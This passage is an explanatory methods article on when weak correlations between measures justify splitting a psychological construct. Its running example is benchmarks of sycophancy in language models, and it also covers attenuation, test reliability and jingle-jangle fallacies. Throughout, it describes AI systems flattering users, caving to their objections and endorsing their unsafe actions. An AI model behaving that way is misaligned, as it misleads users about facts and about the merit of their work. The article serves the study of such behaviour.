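# When weak intercorrelation justifies splitting a psychological construct

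## What it means to split a psychological construct

A psychological construct is a property, such as impulsivity, intelligence or reading comprehension, that researchers can't observe directly and instead infer from several measures. A measure is any single test, task, questionnaire scale or benchmark whose score is meant to reflect the construct. When measures of one construct correlate weakly, researchers often conclude that they reflect several constructs. They then split the original construct into parts, each with its own name, measures and claims. Psychologists have long argued over whether such splits are justified, and people who evaluate AI systems now face the same question about the behavior of language models.

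Suppose a team gives twenty language models two tests, both called "sycophancy". In the first, the model answers a factual question, the user objects, and the score is how often the model abandons a correct answer. In the second, users describe quarrels in which they behaved badly, and the score is how often the model takes their side. Across the models, the two scores correlate at .15. This low correlation could mean that sycophancy is two constructs or that the tests are poor.

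The figure is invented, but the tests are realistic. Sycophancy in a language model is the tendency to agree with, praise or validate a user more than the facts or merits support. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), which presents a questionnaire for rating a model's conversations, defines it more briefly as overly agreeing with and flattering users. The measures vary much more than the definitions. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) lists benchmarks that vary the timing and strength of a user's objection, count the rounds of objection before a model concedes, test for excessive protection of the user's self-image, or check whether a model accepts a false premise in a mathematical proof. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) surveys studies of personal advice that compare models with people and find that the models endorse users' actions more often, even unsafe or unethical ones.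 In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025), Batzner, Stocker and colleagues identified five core ways of measuring sycophancy and criticized researchers for not checking whether people perceive the replies as sycophantic.

Refusal, the other model behavior that matters here, means declining to do what a user asks. It is simpler to define, but its measures do not agree well either. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared the rankings of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Correlations among benchmarks of refusal were often near zero or negative, as were those among benchmarks of bias and among benchmarks of safety detection (telling safe content from unsafe). Sycophancy was not among the paper's seven safety concepts, so its data do not directly resolve the puzzle.

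### How weak is .15?

A correlation coefficient, written r, runs from −1 to 1. To compute it for two tests, we express each model's score on each test as a distance above or below that test's average, measured in standard deviations (the typical spread of scores). We then multiply each model's two distances and average the products over all models. If models that score high on one test tend to score high on the other, most products are positive and so is r.

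There are two common ways to interpret a correlation. Squaring it gives the share of variance that the two sets of scores have in common. It can also be converted into the probability that, of two models picked at random, the one with the higher score on the first test also has the higher score on the second. Liu, Carlson and Kelley (2019), in *Common language effect size for correlations*, credit this second reading to the psychologist William Dunlap. Wuensch (2015), in the lecture note *CL*, gives the formula for this probability as arcsin(r)/π + 0.5, for scores that follow a bell curve. Twenty models make 190 pairs, so multiplying the probability by 190 gives the expected number of pairs that both tests rank in the same order.

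| r | Shared variance | Chance that a pair keeps its order | Expected pairs in the same order, of 190 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% | 95 |
| .15 | about 2% | 55% | 104 |
| .30 | 9% | 60% | 113 |
| .60 | 36% | 70% | 134 |

When two tests of sycophancy correlate at .15, the model that is more sycophantic on one test is also more sycophantic on the other in about 104 of 190 pairs. Coin tosses would pick the right model in about 95.

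Squaring a weak correlation to get shared variance makes it look even weaker. Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, call squaring actively misleading as a guide to size and borrow an example to show why. A player tosses a nickel and a dime and keeps whichever coins land heads. The nickel's result correlates with the payoff at .447 and the dime's at .894, which correctly reflects that a dime is worth twice as much. When the correlations are squared, the nickel "explains" 20% of the variance in the payoff and the dime 80%, as if a dime were worth four nickels.

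Researchers also use words to describe the size of a correlation. The best known labels are from the statistician Jacob Cohen, who called .10 small, .30 medium and .50 large. He recommended using them only when no better basis was available, and according to Funder and Ozer he later told friends that he regretted suggesting them. Gilles Gignac and Eva Szodorai found an average of .19 across 708 correlations from meta-analyses in social and personality psychology, and proposed .10, .20 and .30 as small, typical and relatively large. In biology, Rusakov (2022), in *A misadventure of the correlation coefficient*, reports a rule of thumb that anything under .3 is weak and only values above .7 are strong. *Comparison of different rating scales for the use in Delphi studies* adopts a scheme that labels everything up to .30 "negligible". These cut-offs are all conventions, so a correlation of .35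 can be medium, relatively large, moderate or low, depending on the scheme.

Funder and Ozer argue that effect-size labels mean nothing until someone specifies the comparison and its purpose. The effect of ibuprofen and similar drugs on pain is about r = .14, and people still buy them. A drug and a headache are different things, so any dependable link between them is useful. But two tests that share a name are supposed to measure the same thing, and for that purpose a correlation of .15 is poor by any standard. Most of the conventions come from research on links between different variables, so they are a bad guide to how closely two measures of one construct should agree.

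### Three claims inside the word "unitary"

Someone who says that sycophancy is unitary may mean that its measures rise and fall together across models. They may also mean that one mechanism produces all the behaviors, or that the behaviors have the same causes and consequences, so that whatever makes a model cave in to objections also makes it flatter, and both do the same kind of harm. A correlation across models bears directly only on the first claim. Much of the confusion about splitting comes from inferring the other two claims from that correlation.

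Funder and Ozer cite a correlation of .44 between height and weight among adults in the United States, nearly three times the correlation in the puzzle. Yet nobody concludes that height and weight are one property. An adult who diets loses weight but stays the same height, and bone growth is a different process from fat storage.

Conversely, scores on two tests can be nearly uncorrelated even though a single mechanism drives both behaviors in every model. Suppose all twenty models acquired the same internal habit of deferring to the user, at about the same strength. A correlation reflects only differences between models, and the models hardly differ in this habit. They do differ in how well they know the facts covered by one test and how well they judge the quarrels in the other. Those differences are unrelated and determine the rankings, so the correlation comes out near zero.

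There is an ongoing dispute of this kind about executive functions, the mental abilities people use to control attention and action, such as ignoring distractions, updating what they hold in memory and shifting between tasks. Scores on tests of these abilities correlate, and the natural interpretation is that the tests all draw on some general capacity for control. *The common factor of executive functions* proposes instead that what the scores have in common is only the speed at which people take in information. If that is right, the scores correlate because of differences in this speed rather than in executive control.

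The direct way to check causes and consequences is to compare how two measures relate to variables outside both. Blötner (2025), in *Extending Lawson and Robins' (2021) guideline*, recommends writing down which outside variables two measures should relate to equally, and which differently, before deciding whether they are the same or distinct. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* hints at why this matters. A total score would hide that one facet of the questionnaire, excitement, went with higher trust and a stronger intention to use the model, the opposite of the pattern elsewhere in the scale.

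### One name for two things, two names for one

The jingle fallacy is the assumption that measures with the same name measure the same thing. Edward Thorndike described it in 1904 in *An Introduction to the Theory of Mental and Social Measurements*. Truman Kelley later described the jangle fallacy, the assumption that measures with different names measure different things. *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle* (Wulff and Mata, 2025) gives examples of both from personality questionnaires. "I do unexpected things" and "I can never find anything" are both labeled as orderliness items, though the first seems to be about spontaneity and the second about mess. "I finish whatever I begin" is used to measure both grit and conscientiousness.

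Neither error is rare. Wulff and Mata report that the American Psychological Association's database of tests holds more than 38,000 constructs and 43,000 measures. *Psychological measures aren't toothbrushes* found that 15 different tests in the database are called "job satisfaction scale" and 19 are called "theory of planned behavior questionnaire".

Reading research has a real counterpart to the sycophancy puzzle. Lee, Godwin and colleagues (2024), in *The jingle fallacy in comprehension tests for reading*, gave 91 adults at a British university two standard tests of reading comprehension, and the scores correlated at .22. Earlier studies by some of the same researchers had found correlations of .21 and .15. In the 2024 study, the researchers also tracked the readers' eye movements under easier and harder comprehension questions. Scores on one test, the Nelson-Denny, helped predict how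 readers adapted over the session, but scores on the other, from the Wechsler battery, did not. The researchers concluded that the two tests should not be used interchangeably.

That seems right as practical advice, but it is much weaker as evidence for two kinds of comprehension. A measure's reliability is the share of the variance in its scores that would repeat if someone repeated the measurement, and in this sample the estimates were only .75 for the Nelson-Denny and .62 for the Wechsler test. The formats also differ. People taking the Nelson-Denny read silently and pick answers on a screen, while in the Wechsler test an experimenter asks the questions aloud and writes down the answers. The eye-tracking task also favored the Nelson-Denny, because both used non-fiction passages. The shared name may well be a jingle, but a noisy test and mismatched formats could produce much the same results.

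The jingle fallacy keeps research findings from accumulating, because researchers apply a finding from one test to another test that measures something else. It also gives false assurance. Desai and colleagues give the example of BBQ, a benchmark of social bias. One item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Model rankings on BBQ's accuracy score were closer to rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to rankings on other bias benchmarks. Yet this score is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new commercial model. Similarly, a developer could train a model not to give in when users dispute facts, report that sycophancy has fallen, and release a model that flatters users as much as before.

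The jangle fallacy wastes effort. Groups studying the same thing under different names do not read each other's work, researchers struggle to choose among overlapping measures, and, as Wulff and Mata point out, editors and funders lack a clear standard for judging whether a proposed construct is new. An unjustified split adds to these problems by giving one construct two names. Failing to split a construct that should be split leaves the jingle fallacy in place, with one name covering different things. *Beyond redundancy* argues that current concerns about the spread of constructs focus on jangle, partly because standard statistical tools detect redundancy fairly easily, and that real differences then get dismissed as needless proliferation. Research on executive functions has suffered from both fallacies. *Advancing understanding of executive function impairments and psychopathology* describes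 some clinical studies that drew conclusions about executive function in general from a single task, and others that treated every task as a separate ability.

### The possible verdicts

"One thing or two?" leaves out some of the answers. There are five:

1. One construct. The measures reflect the same property, and the weak correlation has some other explanation.
2. A general factor with specific parts. Something common influences all the measures, and each also reflects something of its own. Many researchers now hold this view of executive functions.
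3. Separate constructs. The measures reflect different properties, and a single name for them misleads.
4. A composite. The construct is by definition a combination of its parts, which need not correlate. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score, which doctors use to check a newborn. It combines five signs, among them heart rate and muscle tone, and a weak correlation between two of them is no objection to it.
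5. Undecided. The evidence fits more than one of the other answers.

Researchers should give up the common name only if they conclude that the constructs are separate. If they find a general factor with specific parts, they should report the parts alongside the total, and if the construct is a composite, they should explain why these parts belong together. The boundaries between these cases are not sharp. If the general factor is weak enough, the difference between specific parts and separate constructs depends on the cutoff someone chooses. *Semantic embeddings reveal and address taxonomic incommensurability in psychological measurement*, which compares personality scales by the similarity of their wording, runs into the same problem and finds no single, straightforward answer to how large a difference must be before two things count as distinct.

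The verdict from the facts in the puzzle is "undecided", because several more ordinary explanations of the .15 correlation need to be ruled out first. Either test may be too unreliable to correlate well with anything. The sample is also small. Even if the twenty models were independent of one another, a 95% interval around .15 would run from about −.31 to .56, and models from the same family are not independent. If most of the models score near the top or the bottom of a test, there is little variation to correlate. The tests may differ in method; for example, one may be multiple choice while the other uses free text judged by another model. Each may also draw on abilities unrelated to sycophancy, such as factual knowledge. The relation may also be real but curved, in which case r understates it.

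## Stating what a single construct would predict

The team with the twenty language models has to decide how high the correlation should be before it can tell whether .15 is too low. It should decide before computing anything, because people who have seen the figure can find a reason why almost any value fits a single construct. The expected value depends on how the construct relates to its measures. The construct may cause the scores, the scores may add up to the construct, or the behaviors may cause one another with no underlying construct.

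### The common-cause model

Most psychological tests assume that the construct causes the scores. Anxiety, for instance, leads a person to agree with "I worry a lot" and also with "I find it hard to relax". Psychologists call such a construct reflective, because the scores reflect it. Each measure then follows the same equation:

score = loading × construct + error

If the score and the construct are both expressed in standard deviations from their averages, the loading is the correlation between them. The error is everything else that affects the score, including chance and stable influences unrelated to the construct, such as a language model's knowledge of the facts in a test of sycophancy.

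If two measures of a construct have loadings a and b, and their errors are unrelated to the construct and to each other, their correlation is a × b. With everything standardized, the correlation is the average product of each case's two scores, and each product has four terms. The three terms that contain an error average out to zero. The fourth is a × b × construct², which averages a × b because the variance of a standardized construct is 1.

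Under the common-cause model, two measures with loadings of .8 and .7 should correlate at .56. Loadings of .39 and .39 would give .15, and so would .9 and .17. The model is therefore consistent with the .15 in the puzzle if at least one test is a poor measure of sycophancy. With only two measures and no stated loadings, no positive correlation can contradict the model.

To make a real prediction, the team has to commit to loadings. The square of a loading is the share of a measure's variance that comes from the construct. Someone who calls a test a measure of sycophancy presumably thinks that sycophancy accounts for at least half of its variance. This requires a loading of at least .71, and two such tests must correlate at .5 or more. A team could defend a lower share, but it would then have to admit that most of the variance in its "sycophancy" score comes from something else.

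With four or more measures, the model also predicts a pattern in the correlations. Take four tests, A to D, with loadings of .8, .7, .6 and .3. A and B correlate at .56 and C and D at .18, and the product of these correlations is .10. The other two ways of pairing the tests give .48 × .21 and .24 × .42, which are also .10. The three products must be equal because each is the product of all four loadings. Suppose instead that A and B correlate at .56, C and D also at .56, and every other pair at .15. The products are then .31, .02 and .02, so one common cause can't explain the correlations. The correlation of .18 in the first example is also weak, but it is consistent with a single cause because it fits the predicted pattern.

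### Composites and the Apgar score

A composite construct, also called formative, reverses the relation between construct and scores:

construct = weight₁ × part₁ + weight₂ × part₂ + …

The equation has no error term because the parts define the total, and it doesn't imply that the parts correlate. The idea that not every construct causes its measures is old in sociology, but Bollen and Bauldry (2011), in *Three Cs in Measurement Models*, credit a 1991 paper by Kenneth Bollen and Richard Lennox with making researchers widely aware of it.

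The Apgar score is a useful composite. Virginia Apgar created it in 1952, according to OpenAnesthesia's *Apgar scoring*. One minute and five minutes after birth, staff give a baby 0, 1 or 2 points for each of five signs: heart rate, breathing, reflexes, muscle tone and skin color. A total of 7 to 10 is reassuring. A baby with very poor color and a baby with no muscle tone can both score 8. The signs may well fail together in a very sick baby, but the score's usefulness doesn't depend on that. If they always failed together, staff would need to check only one.

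*The validity of the diabetes self-management questionnaire*, a study of Hungarian patients, applies the same reasoning to how people manage their diabetes. It recommends judging such an index by how fully it covers the phenomenon and how strongly it relates to outside criteria, and it treats correlation between the parts as undesirable. That last point goes too far, because the parts may correlate positively, negatively or not at all, as *A critical review of scoring options for clinical measurement tools* notes.

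Bollen and Bauldry recommend a thought experiment for deciding which model applies. Imagine that the construct changes, and ask whether all the measures would change with it. Then imagine that one measure changes, and ask whether the construct would. They try this on five questions about health from a national survey in the United States. People who come to feel healthier will probably rate their health higher and be more satisfied with it, so those two answers should correlate. But feeling healthier can't undo last year's hospital stay. The hospital stay affects how healthy people feel, and there is no strong reason to expect it to correlate with having seen a doctor. (Strictly, Bollen and Bauldry distinguish causes of a construct, like the hospital stay, from the parts of a composite, which determine it completely. Neither kind has to correlate, so the distinction matters little for splitting.)

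It also helps to imagine dropping one of the measures. An anxiety questionnaire that loses one of its ten questions still measures anxiety, only a little less well. But if a social interaction score adds up time spent with friends, family, coworkers and strangers, leaving out family changes what "social interaction" means.

People who talk about sycophancy could mean either a common cause or a composite. Some think that a language model that became more deferential would both give in on factual questions more often and take the user's side more often, which commits them to a common cause. Others use the word for a list of ways a model can tell users what they want to hear. In that sense sycophancy is a composite, and the correlation of .15 doesn't count against it.

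### Networks of behaviors

*Being Inconsistent About Consistency*, which builds on Bollen and Lennox, classifies anxiety and depression questionnaires as ones whose items have a common cause. Network theorists in psychiatry doubt even this. They think that insomnia makes people tired, tiredness makes it hard to concentrate, and people are depressed when enough of these symptoms keep one another going, without a hidden depression that produces them all. *Bridging Perspectives*, which combines network theory with measurement methods from clinical practice, likewise describes the hidden cause as an assumption of psychometrics, and finds that the field's core assumptions have limited validity in the clinic.

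The network view predicts weak correlations between distant symptoms, because the correlation between two symptoms depends on how directly they are linked. Suppose that one standard deviation more insomnia causes half a standard deviation more tiredness, that tiredness has the same effect on poor concentration, and that there are no other links. Neighboring symptoms then correlate at .5, but insomnia and poor concentration correlate at only .25. If the chain has one more step with the same effect, the correlation between its two ends drops to about .13.

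Something similar can happen in a conversation with a language model. In *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on these models, Lin (2027) notes that a model's earlier replies become part of the text it responds to, which pushes its later replies toward consistency with them. A model that praises a user's plan may later defend it despite the facts because the praise is already in the conversation. If the team ran both tests in one conversation, the scores could correlate for this reason alone. Running each test in a separate conversation would remove this source of correlation.

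| Model | Expected correlation between two measures | What a weak correlation counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause | The product of their loadings | The claim that both are good measures of one construct |
| Composite | Any value | Nothing by itself |
| Network | High for behaviors with a strong direct link, lower for distant ones | A strong direct link between the two behaviors |

Correlations can't show which of these models is right. Unequal products among four measures can rule out a single common cause, but equal products don't prove that there is one, and Bollen and Bauldry say that no definitive statistical test exists. *Formative and Reflective Models* concludes that Rasch analysis, a common method for building test scales, can't distinguish a common cause from a composite either, because it works only with associations. Brauer, Day and Graham, in *What Kind of Thing Is Your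 Construct*, add that a construct may be a "measurement fiction", a label for things that correlate without any unified cause. They think that socioeconomic status could be a common cause, a composite or a fiction. The team has to base its choice on a theory of what produces the behavior, and it needs that theory before it has the data.

### Across individuals or within one

People who type fast tend to make fewer mistakes than people who type slowly, because they have had more practice. But when any one typist speeds up, they make more mistakes. Speed and mistakes therefore correlate negatively across typists and positively within each typist. A prediction about how two measures correlate has to specify whether it applies across people or within each person.

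Psychologists often mix up these levels. *Intelligence IS Cognitive Flexibility* points out that the standard statistical models of intelligence describe differences between people, while the theories are usually about processes within a person. Researchers still have to test whether the differences have a common cause, even when such a theory seems to imply one.

For language models, correlations can be computed on at least three levels. A correlation across models shows whether the models that score high on one test also score high on the other. A correlation across prompts, within one model, shows whether the situations that bring out one behavior also bring out the other. A correlation across checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training, shows whether two behaviors rise and fall together as training goes on. Correlations across checkpoints can easily mislead, because any two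 scores that both drift upward will correlate. Correlating the changes from each checkpoint to the next is safer.

In this invented example, four language models talk to users about four topics. The first percentage in each cell is how often the model gives up a correct answer when the user objects, and the second is how often it praises the user's poor essay on the same topic.

| Language model | Topic 1 | Topic 2 | Topic 3 | Topic 4 | Average |
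|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 10 | 10, 30 | 30, 10 | 30, 30 | 20, 20 |
| B | 30, 30 | 30, 50 | 50, 30 | 50, 50 | 40, 40 |
| C | 50, 70 | 50, 90 | 70, 70 | 70, 90 | 60, 80 |
| D | 70, 50 | 70, 70 | 90, 50 | 90, 70 | 80, 60 |

Across the four models, the averages for the two behaviors correlate at .80, but within each model the correlation across topics is exactly zero. Model A, for example, gives in more often on topic 3 than on topic 1 but praises no more essays. Replacing model D with model A would greatly reduce both behaviors, but using the topics on which a model gives in to predict where it flatters would work no better than chance.

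The .80 supports the claim that some models are more sycophantic than others in general. The zeros count against a single process that drives both behaviors by switching on for some topics and off for others, but they don't rule out one that runs at the same strength on every topic. The .15 in the original puzzle is a correlation across models, so the correlation across prompts within any of them could be anything.

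If the team pooled all sixteen pairs of numbers across levels, it would get .67, which describes neither level. It would also seem to have sixteen cases when it has only four models. Lin warns about an extreme version of this mistake, in which researchers treat 1,000 replies from one model as replies from 1,000 independent participants.

Even a correlation at the right level may come from something other than a single construct. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) examined results from a public leaderboard of language models. When researchers apply the usual statistical models of human abilities to such results, the "capabilities" they extract often just reflect the size of the language model, because larger models do better on nearly everything. Sycophancy isn't a capability and may not follow size in the same way. Still, a team that predicts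 a correlation across language models should say what else the models differ in, such as size or the developer's training methods, and what correlation those differences would produce on their own.

### When the definitions differ

A prediction also depends on how the construct is defined. Lin defines sycophancy as a bias toward agreeing with users, in which a model tailors its responses to their stated beliefs or preferences. If a user submits a poor essay without comment and the model calls it brilliant, this definition may not cover the response, since the user stated no belief. A broader definition that includes undeserved praise would cover it. If one test follows the narrow definition, another follows the broad one, and their scores barely correlate, the team has found a case of the jingle fallacy, which it could have found by reading the definitions. It has learned little about whether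 sycophancy in either sense is unitary.

Lin also distinguishes sycophancy from acquiescence, a general tendency to say yes. Acquiescence can lead a model to endorse both "I am an extrovert" and "I am an introvert". A test that asks models to answer yes or no to users' false claims would measure both tendencies. A team that accepts Lin's distinction should therefore expect a lower correlation between this test and one that scores free-text answers.

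Composites can share a name but weight their indicators differently. Larroulet Philippi (2026), in *Formative Constructs as Tailored Aggregates*, repeats an example from Keith Markus and Denny Borsboom. One researcher weights income, education and similar indicators to best predict how long people live, and another weights them to best predict how happy people are. Both call the result socioeconomic status, but the two totals may rank people quite differently.

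### Can "composite" rescue anything?

A researcher whose measures don't correlate can always reply that the construct was a composite all along. Since a composite allows any correlation among its parts, the same reply could defend even a construct made of shoe size and taste in music. Some methodologists would rather give up composites altogether. Larroulet Philippi quotes Jeffrey Edwards, who wrote in 2011 that researchers should abandon formative measurement and compared a composite to a survey question that asks about several things but allows only one answer. According to *The Fallacy of the Theoretical Meaning of Formative Constructs*, most authors on the subject now agree with the critics.

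A composite is a bad guide to intervention when its components affect the outcome differently, even if it is carefully defined. Total cholesterol, for example, combines HDL and LDL, which have different effects on heart disease. If a treatment raises total cholesterol, we can't predict its effect on heart disease without knowing which of the two went up.

Larroulet Philippi proposes treating a composite as a summary for a stated purpose rather than as a cause of anything. For example, biologists can combine an animal's size, night vision and camouflage into one measure of how well adapted it is, weighting each trait by how well it predicts survival. If they changed the criterion to reproduction, the weights should change too. This deals with the shoe-size problem because a researcher has to name the criterion and show that the total predicts it. But Larroulet Philippi doubts that it helps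 with socioeconomic status, which has no obvious criterion.

Even the Apgar score needs separate evidence for each use. *Strengths and limitations of the Apgar score* examines separately whether it identifies babies who need resuscitation, predicts how they will fare and tracks changes in the first minutes of life. OpenAnesthesia describes the score as a record of a baby's condition at one moment, and warns against using it to guide resuscitation or to diagnose a lack of oxygen.

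A team that believes sycophancy has a single underlying cause could write down, before testing, that language models differ in a general tendency to defer to users, and that this tendency accounts for at least half of the variance in each test. Across models, the tests should then correlate at .5 or more. The team should also work out how many models it needs. With twenty, a correlation of .15 wouldn't refute the prediction, because its 95% interval reaches .56. Excluding .5 from that interval would take at least 28 independent models.

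A team that prefers a composite would name a criterion instead, such as how often users form a false belief. It would choose the weights using one set of models, then check on another set whether the total predicts the criterion better than either test alone. The team that declared a common cause can still switch to a composite after finding a weak correlation, but that is a new claim and needs a new study.

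## Checking whether noise explains the weak correlation

The team predicted that its two tests of sycophancy would correlate at .5 or more, but they correlated at .15. The prediction assumed that sycophancy accounts for at least half of the variance in each test's scores. That can't be true if a test is too unreliable. For example, if only 30% of the variance would repeat in a second run, no stable property of the language models can account for more than 30%. Before the team splits sycophancy into two constructs, it has to find out how reliable the tests are and how much chance could change a correlation among only twenty models.

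### How unreliable measures lower a correlation

The psychologist Charles Spearman published the formula for this in 1904. It treats each score as the sum of a true score and an error. The true score is the average that a person or a language model would get over endless repetitions of the test, and the error is whatever changes from one repetition to the next. This error excludes stable influences, which the error in the common-cause equation included. Reliability is the variance of the true scores divided by the variance of the observed scores.

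The formula follows in three steps:

1. The covariance of two tests is the average product of each case's distances from the two means. If the errors are unrelated to each other and to the true scores, they average out of this product, so the observed scores have the same covariance as the true scores.
2. To turn a covariance into a correlation, we divide it by both standard deviations. Errors make the observed standard deviations larger. Each one equals the true standard deviation divided by the square root of the test's reliability.
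3. The observed correlation is therefore the true one multiplied by both square roots:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test A × reliability of test B)

Psychologists call this lowering "attenuation." Suppose the true correlation is .60 and the tests have reliabilities of .50 and .40. The square root of .50 × .40 is about .45, so the team should expect to observe a correlation of about .60 × .45, or .27.

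Conversely, dividing the observed correlation by the same square root gives the corrected correlation, an estimate of how the true scores correlate. If both sycophancy tests have a reliability of .30, the observed .15 becomes .15 / .30 = .50. That just reaches the team's threshold, provided the team restates its claim as sycophancy accounting for half of the repeatable variance. If both tests have a reliability of .80, the corrected correlation is only .19, so noise explains little of the shortfall.

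### Estimating reliability

Nobody can observe a true score, so researchers estimate reliability from repeated measurements. In the retest method, the same people take the same test twice, and researchers correlate the two sets of scores. In the split-half method, researchers divide the questions or trials from a single session into halves, often odd-numbered and even-numbered, and correlate the scores on the two halves.

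Both methods work for language models, but a high retest correlation can be misleading. With some settings, a model gives nearly the same answer whenever it gets the same prompt, so the retest correlation will be close to 1 even though the models might rank quite differently on a new set of questions. To check for that, the team has to split its questions or write new ones.

Half a test is noisier than the whole, so the correlation between halves is lower than the reliability of the full test. The Spearman-Brown formula corrects for this, and it also predicts what happens when a test becomes k times as long:

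new reliability = k × old reliability / (1 + (k − 1) × old reliability)

Adding trials raises reliability because true differences between people add up from trial to trial, while errors partly cancel. A test with a reliability of .40 reaches (4 × .40) / (1 + 3 × .40) = .73 with four times the trials. Quadrupling the number of trials again would raise its reliability only to .91.

The team can check the noise explanation by lengthening its two tests. If each test has a reliability of .30 and their true correlation is .50, making both four times as long should raise their reliability to .63 and the observed correlation from .15 to about .32. If the correlation stays near .15 as the tests get longer, noise does not explain why it is weak.

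The two methods can produce very different estimates. In the stop-signal task, people respond quickly to shapes on a screen but must hold back when they hear a tone, and the score estimates how long they need to stop. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, compared odd with even trials and found reliabilities between .82 and .89, but retest reliability after three weeks was .36 in one study and .49 in another. They attribute part of the gap to the software, which shifts the timing of the tone by a small step after each success or failure, so odd and even trials have almost the same timing.

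A claim about lasting differences between people should rely on the retest reliability, which is lower. *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks* analyzed a battery of tasks that more than 250 people completed over several days. It likewise found that reliability rose with the number of trials, but that stable scores may require more than one session.

### Why difference scores are noisy

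Researchers often score sycophancy as the difference between a model's accuracy when questions are asked neutrally and its accuracy on the same questions when a user pushes for a wrong answer. The subtraction makes sense, because a model that doesn't know the answers will do badly with or without pressure. But it also removes much of the real variation between models, while the noise from both measurements remains.

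Suppose that each accuracy has a variance of 1 and a reliability of .90, so that .10 of the variance is error. The two accuracies correlate at .80 across models, mostly because some models know more than others. The variance of the difference is 1 + 1 − 2 × .80 = .40. The errors of both conditions remain, and they contribute .10 + .10 = .20. Half of the variance in the difference is therefore noise, and its reliability is .50. When the two conditions have equal variances, the general formula is:

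reliability of the difference = (average reliability − correlation) / (1 − correlation)

If the two conditions correlated at only .50, the difference between them would have a reliability of .80. A sycophancy score can be unreliable even when both accuracies behind it are excellent measures, so reporting only their reliability gives the wrong impression.

Using only the score under pressure would avoid the problem, and there is some evidence that this kind of change helps. Yangüez, Bediou and colleagues (2023), in *In search of better practice in executive functions assessment*, analyzed 182 children's scores on nine tasks. Statistical models of executive functions more often converged and fitted acceptably when they used scores from the harder condition alone than when they used difference scores. But single-condition scores can also correlate for irrelevant reasons. People who are generally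 fast will be fast on many tasks, and language models with more knowledge will be more accurate under pressure on many tests. Removing the subtraction may therefore raise the correlation without measuring sycophancy any better.

### Strong effects and unreliable rankings

Some of the best-known tasks in psychology use difference scores. In the Stroop task, people name the color in which a word appears, and they are slower when the word names another color. In the flanker task, they report the direction of an arrow while ignoring the arrows around it. Hedge and colleagues note that when many laboratories repeated a set of well-known experiments, the Stroop effect appeared in every attempt. Even such a dependable effect may not be a dependable way to compare people.

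Hedge and colleagues tested this assumption with students who did the tasks in two sessions about three weeks apart. The first two studies started with 50 and 62 participants and used the Stroop, flanker, stop-signal and go/no-go tasks. In the go/no-go task, people press a key for most letters but not for one. A third study, with 42 participants, used three other tasks. The Stroop and flanker tasks had 240 trials in each condition, which is a lot for this field.

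| Score | Retest reliability, first study | Retest reliability, second study |
|---|---|---|
| Stroop: slowing by conflicting words | .60 | .66 |
| Flanker: slowing by conflicting arrows | .40 | .57 |
| Stop-signal: estimated stopping time | .36 | .49 |
| Go/no-go: wrong key presses | .76 | .76 |

Response times in the two separate flanker conditions had reliabilities of .74 and .66 in the first study, higher than the reliability of the difference between them. In the third study, the students identified either a large letter or the small letters that formed it. They were consistently faster with the large letters, but the retest reliability of this advantage was zero. Their answers to an impulsivity questionnaire had reliabilities of about .7 to .9, so it was possible to measure the same students reliably.

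Experimenters want everyone to show about the same effect, because variation between people makes the average less certain. But a correlation depends on that variation. In the flanker task, the typical measurement error was only 15 milliseconds, and reliability was still low because people differed so little. By keeping the tasks that produce consistent effects, researchers have favored tasks that are bad at telling people apart.

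*Large-scale analysis of test–retest reliabilities of self-regulation measures* (Enkavi, Eisenberg and colleagues, 2019) covers a much broader set of measures. It combines a literature review with new data from a battery of questionnaires and 37 cognitive tasks, which some participants completed twice. According to the companion paper, *Uncovering the structure of self-regulation through data-driven ontology discovery*, retest reliabilities averaged .80 for the questionnaires and .45 for the tasks. Reliability varied a lot across tasks, and scores for how strongly people prefer smaller, earlier rewards were among the more reliable.

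With reliabilities like these, we can infer little from a weak correlation. Tasks that seem to share a process often correlate weakly, and in *A psychometrics of individual differences in experimental tasks* (2019), Jeffrey Rouder and Julia Haaf asked whether this is because people vary too little on them or because the processes really differ. In *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations* (2023), Rouder, Kumar and Haaf tried to find out how much of the weakness is due to noise. Across twelve publications, the correlation between Stroop and flanker scores ranged from −.05 to .23. Some researchers take such figures as evidence that inhibition, the ability to suppress a distraction or an impulse, isn't a single ability.

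Rouder and colleagues obtained the individual trials from 24 data sets and separated variation between people from variation between one person's trials. In a typical data set, people's true effects had a standard deviation of 25 milliseconds, while one person's response times varied from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 200. The true variance is therefore 25² = 625. With 100 trials per condition, trial noise adds 2 × 200² / 100 = 800 to the variance of the measured difference between conditions, so the reliability is 625 / 1,425 = .44. If both tasks have this reliability, a true correlation of .80 between them will appear as about .35.

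Adding participants doesn't correct the attenuation. The estimated correlation converges on the attenuated value, so a study with thousands of people and few trials per person can produce a precise but wrong estimate. Adding trials does help, but Rouder and colleagues calculate that estimating each person's effect with a standard error of 10 milliseconds would take about 800 trials per condition, and people get tired and bored well before that. Redesigning the task may be more practical. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* reports that tasks that push people to process the conflicting information gave reliable individual scores in under 100 trials.

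Rouder and colleagues also explain why the true differences between people are so small. The average Stroop effect is about 60 milliseconds, and presumably nobody is truly faster when the word conflicts with the color. With an average that close to zero and nobody below zero, people's effects can't be very spread out. Likewise, if user pressure lowers language models' accuracy by three points on average and never raises it, most models' drops must be within a few points of one another. A sycophancy test with a small average effect will therefore need many questions to rank models.

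### Limits of the correction

It would be convenient if the team could simply divide by the square root and trust the answer. There are several reasons not to.

The first problem with the correction is that it can produce a correlation above 1, which is impossible for a true correlation. This happens when chance pushes the observed correlation above the highest value that the reliabilities allow. When Rouder and colleagues simulated realistic tasks with a true correlation of .80, the corrected values ranged from .38 to 1.72, and about 10% were above 1.

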